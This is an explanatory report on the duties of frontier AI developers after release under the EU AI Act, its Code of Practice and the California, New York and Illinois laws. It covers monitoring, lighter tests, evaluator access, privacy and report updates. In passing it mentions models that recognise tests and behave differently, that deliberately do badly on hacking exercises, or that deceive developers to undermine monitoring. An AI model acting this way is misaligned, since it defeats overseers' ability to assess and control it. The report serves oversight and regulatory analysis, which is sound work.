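# Duties to monitor, reassess and report on frontier AI models after release

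## The rules and the companies they bind

Post-release duties require developers of "frontier" AI models, the most capable of their day, to monitor a model once others can use it, reassess its dangers when something changes, and inform a regulator or the public. The European Union and California already impose such duties, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Only a few companies have the money and computing power to train frontier models.

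The duties exist because a test before release goes out of date. When a developer judges a new model's risk acceptable and puts it on sale, that judgement holds for the model as tested, with the tools, computing power and uses the testers thought of. Some months later, the developer may have trained the model further, connected it to a web browser or let it compute longer over each answer, and customers may be using it in ways nobody tried. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), put online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists grounds for revising a model's risk report. They include a material change in capability through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power a model uses while it answers).

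A travel agency that wants an assistant for its website can illustrate the terms. The agency first rents a model, which is a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a customer's message into a reply. The model alone can describe how to book a flight but cannot book one. The agency adds instructions, a chat window and a filter for abusive messages, and the resulting product is a system. The agency's programmers then write a scaffold, which is software that lets the model search timetables, remember a customer's earlier trips and try again when a booking fails. The assistant can now buy tickets, although the weights have not changed. If the agency then trains the model on its past correspondence so that it learns the agency's fare rules, that is fine-tuning, which does change the weights.

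How much of this the original developer can see depends on how the model is released. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, every request from the agency passes through those servers. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them without the developer knowing. A model that has learned to buy plane tickets raises little concern, but the same steps can turn a model that explains software flaws into a system that finds and exploits them.

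### The European law and its voluntary code

The binding law in Europe is the AI Act, whose Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into their own products. According to the law firm summary Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models generally and covers matters such as documentation and copyright. Article 51 sets the criteria for identifying models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 55 places further obligations on providers of those models, including reporting serious incidents. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider in some circumstances, but only for the modification.

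These rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Latham & Watkins note that the exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the heavier obligations by publishing a model's weights.

The Code came out on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, and the relevant one, on safety and security, is only for providers under Article 55. That chapter has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose.

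Signing the Code has a definite but limited legal effect. In its invitation to companies, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Signatories therefore know what they have to do and have a good idea of what the regulator will check. Signing does not give them immunity, though, and the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

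On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code. The best-known developers among them are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The other fifteen are IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo and Dweve. xAI, which is not one of the 21, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

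The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies have the duties this report covers, because any provider of a general-purpose model may sign, whatever its size. The Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on a signatory until it has a model with systemic risk. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the text, the chairs who led the drafting of that chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk obligations.

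A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the same articles of the Act by other means. According to Latham & Watkins, the company must explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how its measures achieve compliance. The firm expects that the AI Office may in practice look for standards comparable to the Code's, but adds that holding non-signatories to the Code itself would undermine the Code's voluntary character. So if Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must meet all the requirements of Article 55, but it has not committed to following Measure 3.5 or 7.6 of the Code. xAI is in the same position with the Code's transparency and copyright measures.

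### Three American state laws

In the United States, the duties come from individual states, and California was the first to adopt them. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. In its findings, the legislature gave a reason for looking beyond release: incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

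SB 53 distinguishes two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework, which is a written procedure for managing catastrophic risk. In addition, it must include summaries of its risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from its own internal use of its models.

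New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced its substance through a chapter amendment, a bill that revises a newly passed law. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, so descriptions of the Act from before that date can mislead. The replacement text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities so far as they do academic research on AI models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

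New York adds a filing requirement to the Californian pattern. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened a portal through which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January. The statute also requires the basic transparency report and incident reports from every frontier developer, as the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act* (2026), correctly sets out. The Paypers' report is therefore too narrow when it describes the Act as a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

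The last of the three laws is Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two, it requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its requirements start later. The duty to write and publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

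From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise, in each transparency report, the assessments they made under their frameworks, but it will not require them to have a framework until a year later. This gap is probably harmless, since companies of that size will normally have a framework already because of SB 53.

All three states rely on disclosure and on holding large developers to procedures the developers wrote themselves, whereas the Code sets detailed measures for every signatory. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' choice on the ground that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument about the content of safety measures, but a weaker reason for leaving open how often a developer should reassess a model, because a requirement to reassess at set intervals does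 not depend on which techniques are current.

### Which models and which risks

The four regimes use the computing power spent on training as a rough stand-in for capability. One "operation" is a single arithmetic step.

| Rules | Training computation | Revenue test | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act (and the Code) | Above 10^25 operations: presumption of systemic risk | None | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
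| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations: frontier model | Over $500 million for the extra duties of large developers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations: frontier model | Over $500 million for the extra duties of large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations: frontier model | Over $500 million for the extra duties of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

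The European threshold is a tenth of the states'. For example, the AI Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but none of the three states would count it as a frontier model. A provider can contest the European presumption, whereas the state threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model.

Both thresholds count only the computation used in training. The state laws add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore become a frontier model if its developer spent another 2 × 10^25 on improving it. The same model would stay below the threshold if the developer instead gave it better tools or a hundred times more computing power per answer. These are two of the three ways of gaining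 capability that the Code mentions, and neither counts toward whether a model is covered.

Opinions differ on whether the thresholds cover too much or too little. The Code's chairs feared they would cover too much. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that only a handful of models once exceeded 10^25 operations but that, on some estimates, hundreds would within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the figure, create a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore tests based on capability. The California Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in its findings that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. The revenue test adds to that concern, because a young laboratory with little income can train a very capable model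 and still have only the basic duties.

The regimes also differ in the harms they are meant to prevent. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as Latham & Watkins paraphrase it, defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims.

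Catastrophic risk, the term in all three state laws, is much narrower. The California Legislature defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
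- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion is relevant to scaffolds, and its scope could depend heavily on how a court reads "materially".

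If a popular model gave bad medical advice that harmed thousands of people one at a time, that could be a systemic risk in Europe. It would not be a catastrophic risk in California, because the harm would not come from a single incident and bad advice is not on California's list.

### Watching, reassessing and telling

These instruments impose three kinds of duties after release. A duty to monitor requires the developer to gather information about a released model, for instance by following public forums where users share ways to misuse it. A duty to reassess requires the developer to repeat some or all of its risk assessment, on a schedule or after a change. A duty to report requires the developer to disclose information, either confidentially to a regulator or publicly on a website.

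The duties depend on one another. A developer that must reassess a model when its capabilities change, but need not look for changes, will mostly respond to changes it made itself. Under the Code, one stated purpose of monitoring is to establish whether a model's risk report needs an update. Under the state laws, monitoring is tied to reassessment only if the developer writes that link into its framework.

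- AI Act: reassessing and telling, in general terms, with the working detail in the Code.
- The Code: watching (Measure 3.5), reassessing (Measures 1.2 and 7.6) and telling the AI Office (Measure 7.7 and Commitment 9).
- SB 53: telling, through transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments; watching and reassessing only as far as a large developer's own framework provides for them.
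- RAISE Act: telling, by the same three routes and a registration statement; watching and reassessing again only through the framework.
- SB 315: telling, from 2027, by the same routes as in New York; watching and reassessing only through the framework, which becomes compulsory in 2028 together with the yearly audit.

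## Monitoring a model after release

A test before release can mislead even on the day the developer runs it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why. A model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, and no laboratory can reproduce the variety of ways in which people will use it. Some models have also recognised tests as tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. A developer that wants to know what its model does in the world therefore has to keep monitoring it after release. Among the rules described above, only the Code specifies how to do this.

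### The duty in Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to conduct post-market monitoring of a model from the time they place it on the market until they retire it from the market.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information for two main purposes: to determine whether the model's systemic risk is still acceptable, and whether its Model Report, the document that justifies that judgement to the AI Office, needs an update. Suppose a company released a model that explains software flaws, and justified the release by arguing that the model could not combine several flaws into a working attack. A year later, a researcher posts a scaffold that lets the model do this. The post is the kind of information Measure 3.5 is meant to capture, and it is relevant to both purposes. Signatories must also use their "best efforts" to collect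 information for another of the Code's requirements, a forecast of when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now.

The information must concern the model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive), its affordances or its effects. A signatory would find it hard to argue that monitoring only one of these is enough, even though the Code joins them with "and/or". The monitoring must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a recital directs readers to interpret every measure in light of that objective.

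A signatory that builds its own model into its own products must monitor the model there too, although the chapter otherwise deals with models rather than systems. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant must monitor what the model does with the assistant's file access and ability to run programs, as well as how the bare model answers questions. The rule does not cover products that customers build on the same model, but the general duty to gather information still applies to the model inside them.

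The parts of the measure differ in force:

| Part of Measure 3.5 | Force |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring that suits the two main purposes | Mandatory |
| Monitoring the model inside the signatory's own systems | Mandatory if it has such systems |
| Access for independent evaluators | Mandatory, with an exemption for models no riskier than an accepted one |
| Information for forecasts of higher risk tiers | Best efforts |
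| The eleven example methods | The signatory must take them into account but need not use any particular one |

The eleven methods fall into four kinds:

- **Hearing from people:** end-user feedback, reporting channels that may be anonymous, incident reporting forms, bug bounties (rewards for people who find faults) and frequent dialogue with affected groups.
- **Supporting outside research:** community-run evaluations with public leaderboards, and scientific study of the model with universities, civil society, regulators or independent researchers.
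- **Searching public places:** software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, for patterns of use.
- **Examining what only the developer holds:** privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, records of breaches of the terms of use and of the incidents that followed, and features hidden from outsiders, such as a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer.

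A signatory may reject any of these, but it must consider them first. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so it can show the AI Office, on request, that it has followed the Code. A company without a bug bounty could reasonably explain that its reporting channel serves the same purpose, but one that used none of the eleven would find it difficult to show that its monitoring was appropriate.

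There is a good case for this flexibility because the methods are new. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They found agreement on the need for monitoring but few established practices, few validated methods and no common vocabulary. It was still unclear how often to monitor and how much of the work to automate. The study collected published cases and practitioners' views but did not test which methods catch which problems, so it is little help to a regulator choosing between them.

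The same uncertainty makes the duty difficult to supervise, because the AI Office will struggle to prove that a signatory's monitoring is bad if nobody can say what good monitoring looks like. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained to signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 how analysis of a model's use after release can support monitoring and complement earlier tests. This guidance is useful, but it does not make any of the eleven methods compulsory.

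### Short tests at trigger points

Monitoring mostly means gathering information from outside, but a signatory must also keep testing the model itself. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout the model's life, before and after release, at what the Code calls trigger points, which are dates or events chosen in advance. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The signatory chooses the trigger points and must describe and justify its choice in its framework.

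For the model that explains software flaws, a framework might require an automated set of hacking exercises every three months. It might also require them when the company opens the model to the general public after a trial with 500 security firms, allows ten times more computing power per answer, or connects the model to a tool that runs code. If the model then solves exercises it used to fail, the company has to consider the result together with its monitoring and any serious incidents. Depending on what these show, the company must broaden or deepen its assessment or repeat the full one.

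These tests are "lighter" because they need not meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code. A full evaluation requires rigorous methods, a qualified team and enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Few companies could do all that every time they changed a setting, so they are more likely to run an automated test that takes an afternoon.

However, the exemption also covers the Code's rules on elicitation in Appendix 3. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do. In a full evaluation, testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, for example by giving it better tools or fine-tuning it. A lighter test can omit this, so the quarterly hacking exercises might show no change while a skilled outsider gets much further using the same model with a better scaffold. One way to discover this is to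 search software repositories for new scaffolds, which the company can then add to its own tests.

The choice of trigger points also matters more than the flexible wording suggests. A developer that hosts its model largely controls triggers such as user access, inference compute and affordances. Testing at fixed intervals can also pick up progress made by others, if the company updates its tools between tests. But time is only one example on the Code's list, and a company could leave it out of its framework if it could justify doing so.

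### Access for independent evaluators

A developer has reasons not to search thoroughly for dangers in a product it is selling. Measure 3.5 partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate access, free of charge, after release. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the signatory for money, operations or management, and the signatory does not control its conclusions.

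The access covers the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question, its chain of thought if it has one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, which tries to carry out every request because it hasn't been trained to refuse. With it, an evaluator can tell whether a model is unable to do something or only refuses to. If the public version refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator can't tell from the refusal whether it could write one for someone who got around the safeguards.

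A helpful-only version is also dangerous in the wrong hands, so the Code lets a signatory admit fewer evaluators to it, choose them by stricter criteria and impose tighter security. The signatory can provide access through an interface on its own servers, on hardware it supplies, on site or by publishing the weights. Publishing the weights of the ordinary version therefore gives everyone access to that version, but a signatory that holds back a version with fewer safeguards must still give evaluators access to it.

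The evaluators get some protection in return for their work. The signatory may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing an evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. The protection depends on the evaluator's conduct, however. It does not cover people who:

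- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately use confidential user data in breach of EU law, or mishandle such data if they come across it;
- deliberately use their access for activities that put the public at significant risk;
- use their findings to threaten the company or others;
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This seems a sensible compromise, since the company has time to fix a fault before others can exploit it but can't suppress an embarrassing result indefinitely by promising a fix.

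The weak point is the selection of evaluators. The Code does not set a number of evaluators, and the signatory publishes and applies its own selection criteria. If a company accepts one of ten applicants, the other nine have no right of appeal under Measure 3.5. Before release, Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to ensure that qualified outsiders evaluate the model, subject to exceptions such as a failed search for suitable ones. After release, the signatory only has to give evaluators access. No one has to carry out an evaluation, and the measure does not require the signatory to pay evaluators for their time.

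The duty also does not apply to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the signatory has already found acceptable or that was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model would often meet these conditions. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the requirements it had skipped.

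### What a developer can see

All of this supposes that the developer can find out how people use its model, which depends heavily on how they reach it. Four common arrangements give very different views:

| How people reach the model | What the developer can usually see | What usually remains hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own app | Whole conversations, account details, feedback and the model's use of built-in tools | What users do with the answers elsewhere |
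| The developer's API, a connection through which other companies' software sends requests | Requests, answers, volume and the customer's identity | The customer's own users and most of its scaffold |
| A cloud company's resale service, or a contract that forbids keeping records | Whatever the reseller passes on, or checks made while a request is being processed | Often the text itself, and any way to go back over old requests |
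| Downloaded weights | Public traces such as posts, code, malware and research papers | Private use and private changes to the model |

When someone uses a model to break into a company's network, how easily the developer can detect it depends on how they access the model. In the developer's own app, the whole attempt may appear in a few long conversations under one account. Through an API, the attacker's software could split the work into several thousand short requests that each look like ordinary programming help, and the developer would have to connect them to notice the attack. If the attacker went through a reseller, the records that connect the requests might belong to another company. If the attacker ran downloaded weights, the developer might first learn of the attack from news reports.

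Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggle with these divisions. The difficulties they list include poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents, and logging across infrastructure spread over many machines and owners. The Code's recitals recognise the value of cooperation with licensees and downstream companies, which may involve agreements to share information. But Measure 3.5 does not require signatories to put information-sharing clauses in their contracts.

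It does not exempt any of the four arrangements either. A signatory that promises its customers not to keep their data has chosen to limit what it can see, but it must still carry out appropriate monitoring. It could screen requests automatically as they pass through, keep counts without the text, or ask customers to report misuse. A stricter AI Office might object that a company should not sell its most capable model on terms that prevent it from noticing an attack. The wording is consistent with either view, and the outcome of a dispute would probably depend on how dangerous the model was.

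Monitoring is hardest when the weights are open, because the developer cannot see how people use their own copies and no later agreement can change that. The developer can still search public sources and support outside research, which covers much of the Code's list. It could also delay publishing the weights. Measure 5.1's examples of safety measures include widening access gradually on the basis of monitoring and not publishing the weights at first. A company could offer the model through its own servers for six months, study how people use and attack it, and only then decide whether to publish the weights.

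It is also unclear when the duty ends for such models. If monitoring stops once the model is no longer available on the market, a developer might claim to have retired it by removing the download from its website, even though existing copies would still work and other sites might still distribute them. The glossary does not specify whether the developer must keep monitoring the model in that case.

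### Monitoring and privacy

When the developer handles the traffic, its logs are its richest source of information, but also the most intrusive. People tell assistants about illnesses, lawsuits and unannounced products, and a duty to monitor could become an excuse to read all of it. The Code's example covers only "privacy-preserving" logging and analysis of inputs, outputs and metadata (information about a request, such as its time and length). The Code also leaves signatories' confidentiality duties under EU law in place.

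One way to monitor use while protecting privacy is to study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. A program first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. It then groups similar descriptions and discards any group with fewer than, say, 50 users. An analyst might learn, without opening any conversations, that 400 accounts asked for help with the same software flaw last week. Metadata can also reveal some things without any text. An account that jumps from 20 requests an hour to 20,000 has probably connected the model to a scaffold.

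This works well for tracking trends, which are a large part of what a signatory needs to know. It shows which tasks people now give the model, which tools they connect to it and whether a use that the risk assessment treated as rare has become common. It works less well for serious misuse by a few people, because the cut-off that protects the privacy of individual users, such as a patient asking questions, also hides a lone attacker. The dangers on the Code's list, such as help with a biological weapon, require only a few people.

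To find those few, a developer has to check individual requests. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise a particular kind of content, can scan each request so that the developer stores only those it flags. Staff can then open flagged conversations under strict rules on who may read them and how long the company keeps them. Far fewer people lose their privacy than if employees browsed freely, but some still do, including people flagged by mistake. If one request in a million is truly dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand harmless requests for each dangerous one. The privacy objection is therefore a strong reason to limit individual checks to the gravest risks and use grouped data for everything else, but it does not defeat the case for monitoring.

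The public will see little of the results in either case. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny of the companies' practices. The criticism is fairly strong for monitoring, because outsiders can rerun a published test on a released model but cannot reconstruct a developer's usage data.

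### Why California and New York have no equivalent

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a general duty to monitor released models. In SB 53, the California Legislature lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to cybersecurity. Monitoring after release is not on the list, and the closest subject is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, lists the same ten subjects in the version introduced in January 2026. That version requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach.

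Identifying incidents is difficult without some monitoring, so a credible framework will probably include it, but the developer decides how much. One company could promise to scan all traffic for signs of weapons work and another could promise to read emailed complaints, and both would have addressed the subject. Because the two laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, a company that promises more can be penalised for more, which gives it an incentive to promise less. Smaller frontier developers need no framework, so they lack even a self-imposed duty to monitor.

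The reporting clauses don't fill the gap. California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it. A company that doesn't look may discover nothing, and the law doesn't start the deadline when the company should have known. New York's deadline starts earlier, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying its conclusion, but the deadline still depends on facts the company already has, and the bill doesn't require it to look for more.

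In their findings, the California and New York legislatures both treat incident reports as a form of monitoring by the state. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, which helps when a developer has missed an incident or kept quiet about it. Every frontier developer's transparency report must include a way for people to contact the developer, although neither law specifies what the developer must do with the messages.

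Relying on incidents means learning about risks late, because most of the events on the states' list involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to undermine its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A new scaffold that doubles a model's skill at hacking is not an incident until someone does enough damage with it, but under the Code, a signatory's monitoring should detect it before then.

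New York could narrow the difference by regulation. The New York State Senate gave the new office power to consider further reporting and publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. The office could probably require large developers to disclose what their monitoring has found. It is less certain whether it could also order them to monitor, because that power concerns only reporting and publication.

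The gap may matter less for companies that have signed the Code than it appears from the statutes. CSET considers it unlikely that developers will train separate models for separate jurisdictions, given the cost. A signatory that sells the same model in the EU and California must monitor it under Measure 3.5. If that monitoring uncovers a critical safety incident, the company has also discovered the incident for the purposes of SB 53, which can start California's reporting deadline. A frontier developer that has not signed the Code has no such detailed monitoring duty.

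## When the EU Code requires a new assessment and an updated report

A company may learn from monitoring and short tests that its model has changed or that people have found new uses for it. Measure 7.6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets out when the company must then reassess the model and revise its Model Report.

### The test and its five examples

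A Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. This can happen without any change to the model, and even a substantial change, such as an improvement in its Portuguese, may not weaken the justification.

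Measure 7.6 gives five examples of sufficient grounds:

1. A condition has come about that the signatory itself named in advance as fatal to its justification.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
3. The way people use the model or build it into systems has changed materially or will do so.
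4. A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
5. Other developments suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because its tests poorly predict behaviour outside the laboratory or because much better testing methods now exist.

The first ground depends on Measure 7.2, which requires the signatory to state in the report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, the developer of the model that explains software flaws might write that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable unless the model solves more than 20 of 50 standard hacking exercises or gains a tool that runs code. If either happens, nobody has to debate what "materially" means. Because the company writes the list, it has a reason to name only unlikely conditions. But the AI Office can read the list as soon as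 it has the report, and the other four grounds apply whatever the list contains.

The fourth ground is broad. It covers near misses, meaning serious incidents that could have happened but did not, and a "similar" model can belong to another company if its capabilities, propensities and affordances seem materially the same. Read literally, it would give every signatory with a comparable model grounds for an update after a narrowly averted attack using one company's model. Measure 1.3, the rule on revising frameworks, has a narrower version of this example that covers only incidents likely to indicate that a model's risks are not acceptable. A sensible reading of Measure 7.6 would include a similar limit, because its examples illustrate a test of whether the justification still stands.

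The fifth ground can apply even if the model has not changed. For example, if researchers showed that models of a certain type recognise standard hacking exercises as tests and deliberately do badly on them, a developer whose justification rests on low scores in those exercises would have to reconsider that justification.

### The full assessment behind an update

A company cannot comply by editing a few paragraphs. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever the test in Measure 7.6 is met, and also for the routine six-monthly update described below. The assessment has four steps:

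1. **Identify the risks.** The signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The signatory gathers general information, tests the model, works out the paths from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also uses what its monitoring has found.
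3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria from its own framework, usually tiers of capability, and judges both each risk and the overall risk.
4. **Reduce any unacceptable risk and start again.** It adds safeguards or tighter security and goes back to the first step.

The signatory may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If the flaw-explaining model gains a tool that runs code, its developer will need to redo the work on cyberattacks and probably on loss of control, but the earlier analysis of political manipulation may still hold. Allowing reuse is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but it also lets the company decide how much of the assessment to redo, and the AI Office finds out only when it reads the result.

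Unlike the lighter tests at trigger points, the tests in the second step must meet the Code's full standards, including those for outside evaluators. A company should therefore plan for weeks of work.

The updated report must update all the original contents and add a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, so the AI Office can learn of some planned changes and ask about them before they reach customers. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail where their size requires it.

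### Deadlines

The time a signatory has depends on what prompted the update:

| Reason for the update | Deadline for finishing it |
| --- | --- |
| The signatory deliberately changes the model and offers the changed version on the market | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines the justification | Within a reasonable time after the signatory becomes aware of it |
| Six months have passed, and the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market | At least every six months |

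The first deadline is the strictest, and it covers the assessment as well as the report. A company chooses when to launch a new feature, so it is fair to expect it to finish both before the launch. The deadline in the second row is looser because the company can't control when someone outside the company publishes a dangerous discovery.

The six-monthly update has three exemptions. A signatory can skip it if:

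- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the AI Office last received a report;
- the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted model for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

The first exemption does not contain the word "materially", unlike the second of the five grounds, so even a minor change may prevent a company from using it. Adding a small tool, for example, may not require an immediate update but may still oblige the company to deliver a report at the end of the six months. However, the six-month cycle applies only to a signatory's most capable models. Once a company has released several stronger models, an older one may drop out of the cycle even if millions of people still use it. After that, only the general test in Measure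 7.6 can require an update.

Finishing an update and showing it to the AI Office are separate duties. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory company must give the office access within five business days of a "confirmed" update, one that has passed the company's own approval procedure. The report must be complete, except for passages that national security law requires the company to remove. For a discovery made outside the company, the company has a reasonable time to finish the update, then five business days from approval to give access, and the Code sets no maximum for the total time.

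When a company changes a model deliberately, the AI Office may receive the updated report after customers receive the new feature. The company must finish updating the report before launch, but the five days for submitting it can end after launch, and Measure 7.7 does not impose a waiting period. For a first Model Report, however, the office must normally have access by the time the model goes on the market.

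A signatory may delay delivery of a report or an update by up to 15 business days to make it easier to place a model on the market. The delay is allowed only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the company's justification for proceeding, the conditions under which that justification would fail, an account of how the company made the decision, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The company must still assess the model before launching it.

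### A tool in May, more computing power in October

A hypothetical company places its flaw-explaining model on the EU market on 1 February 2027. It runs the model on its own servers, and its report lists the two conditions suggested above: a tool that runs code and success in more than 20 of the 50 exercises. In spring the company decides to add a code-running tool.

The tool satisfies the first condition and changes the model's affordances, so the company needs a full assessment before launch. The European Commission also treats tools as significant for the models behind AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In its preliminary view, a model's use of tools or its level of autonomy can determine whether the model counts as having systemic risk. The model now solves 12 exercises in the company's tests, and the company concludes that the risk is still acceptable.

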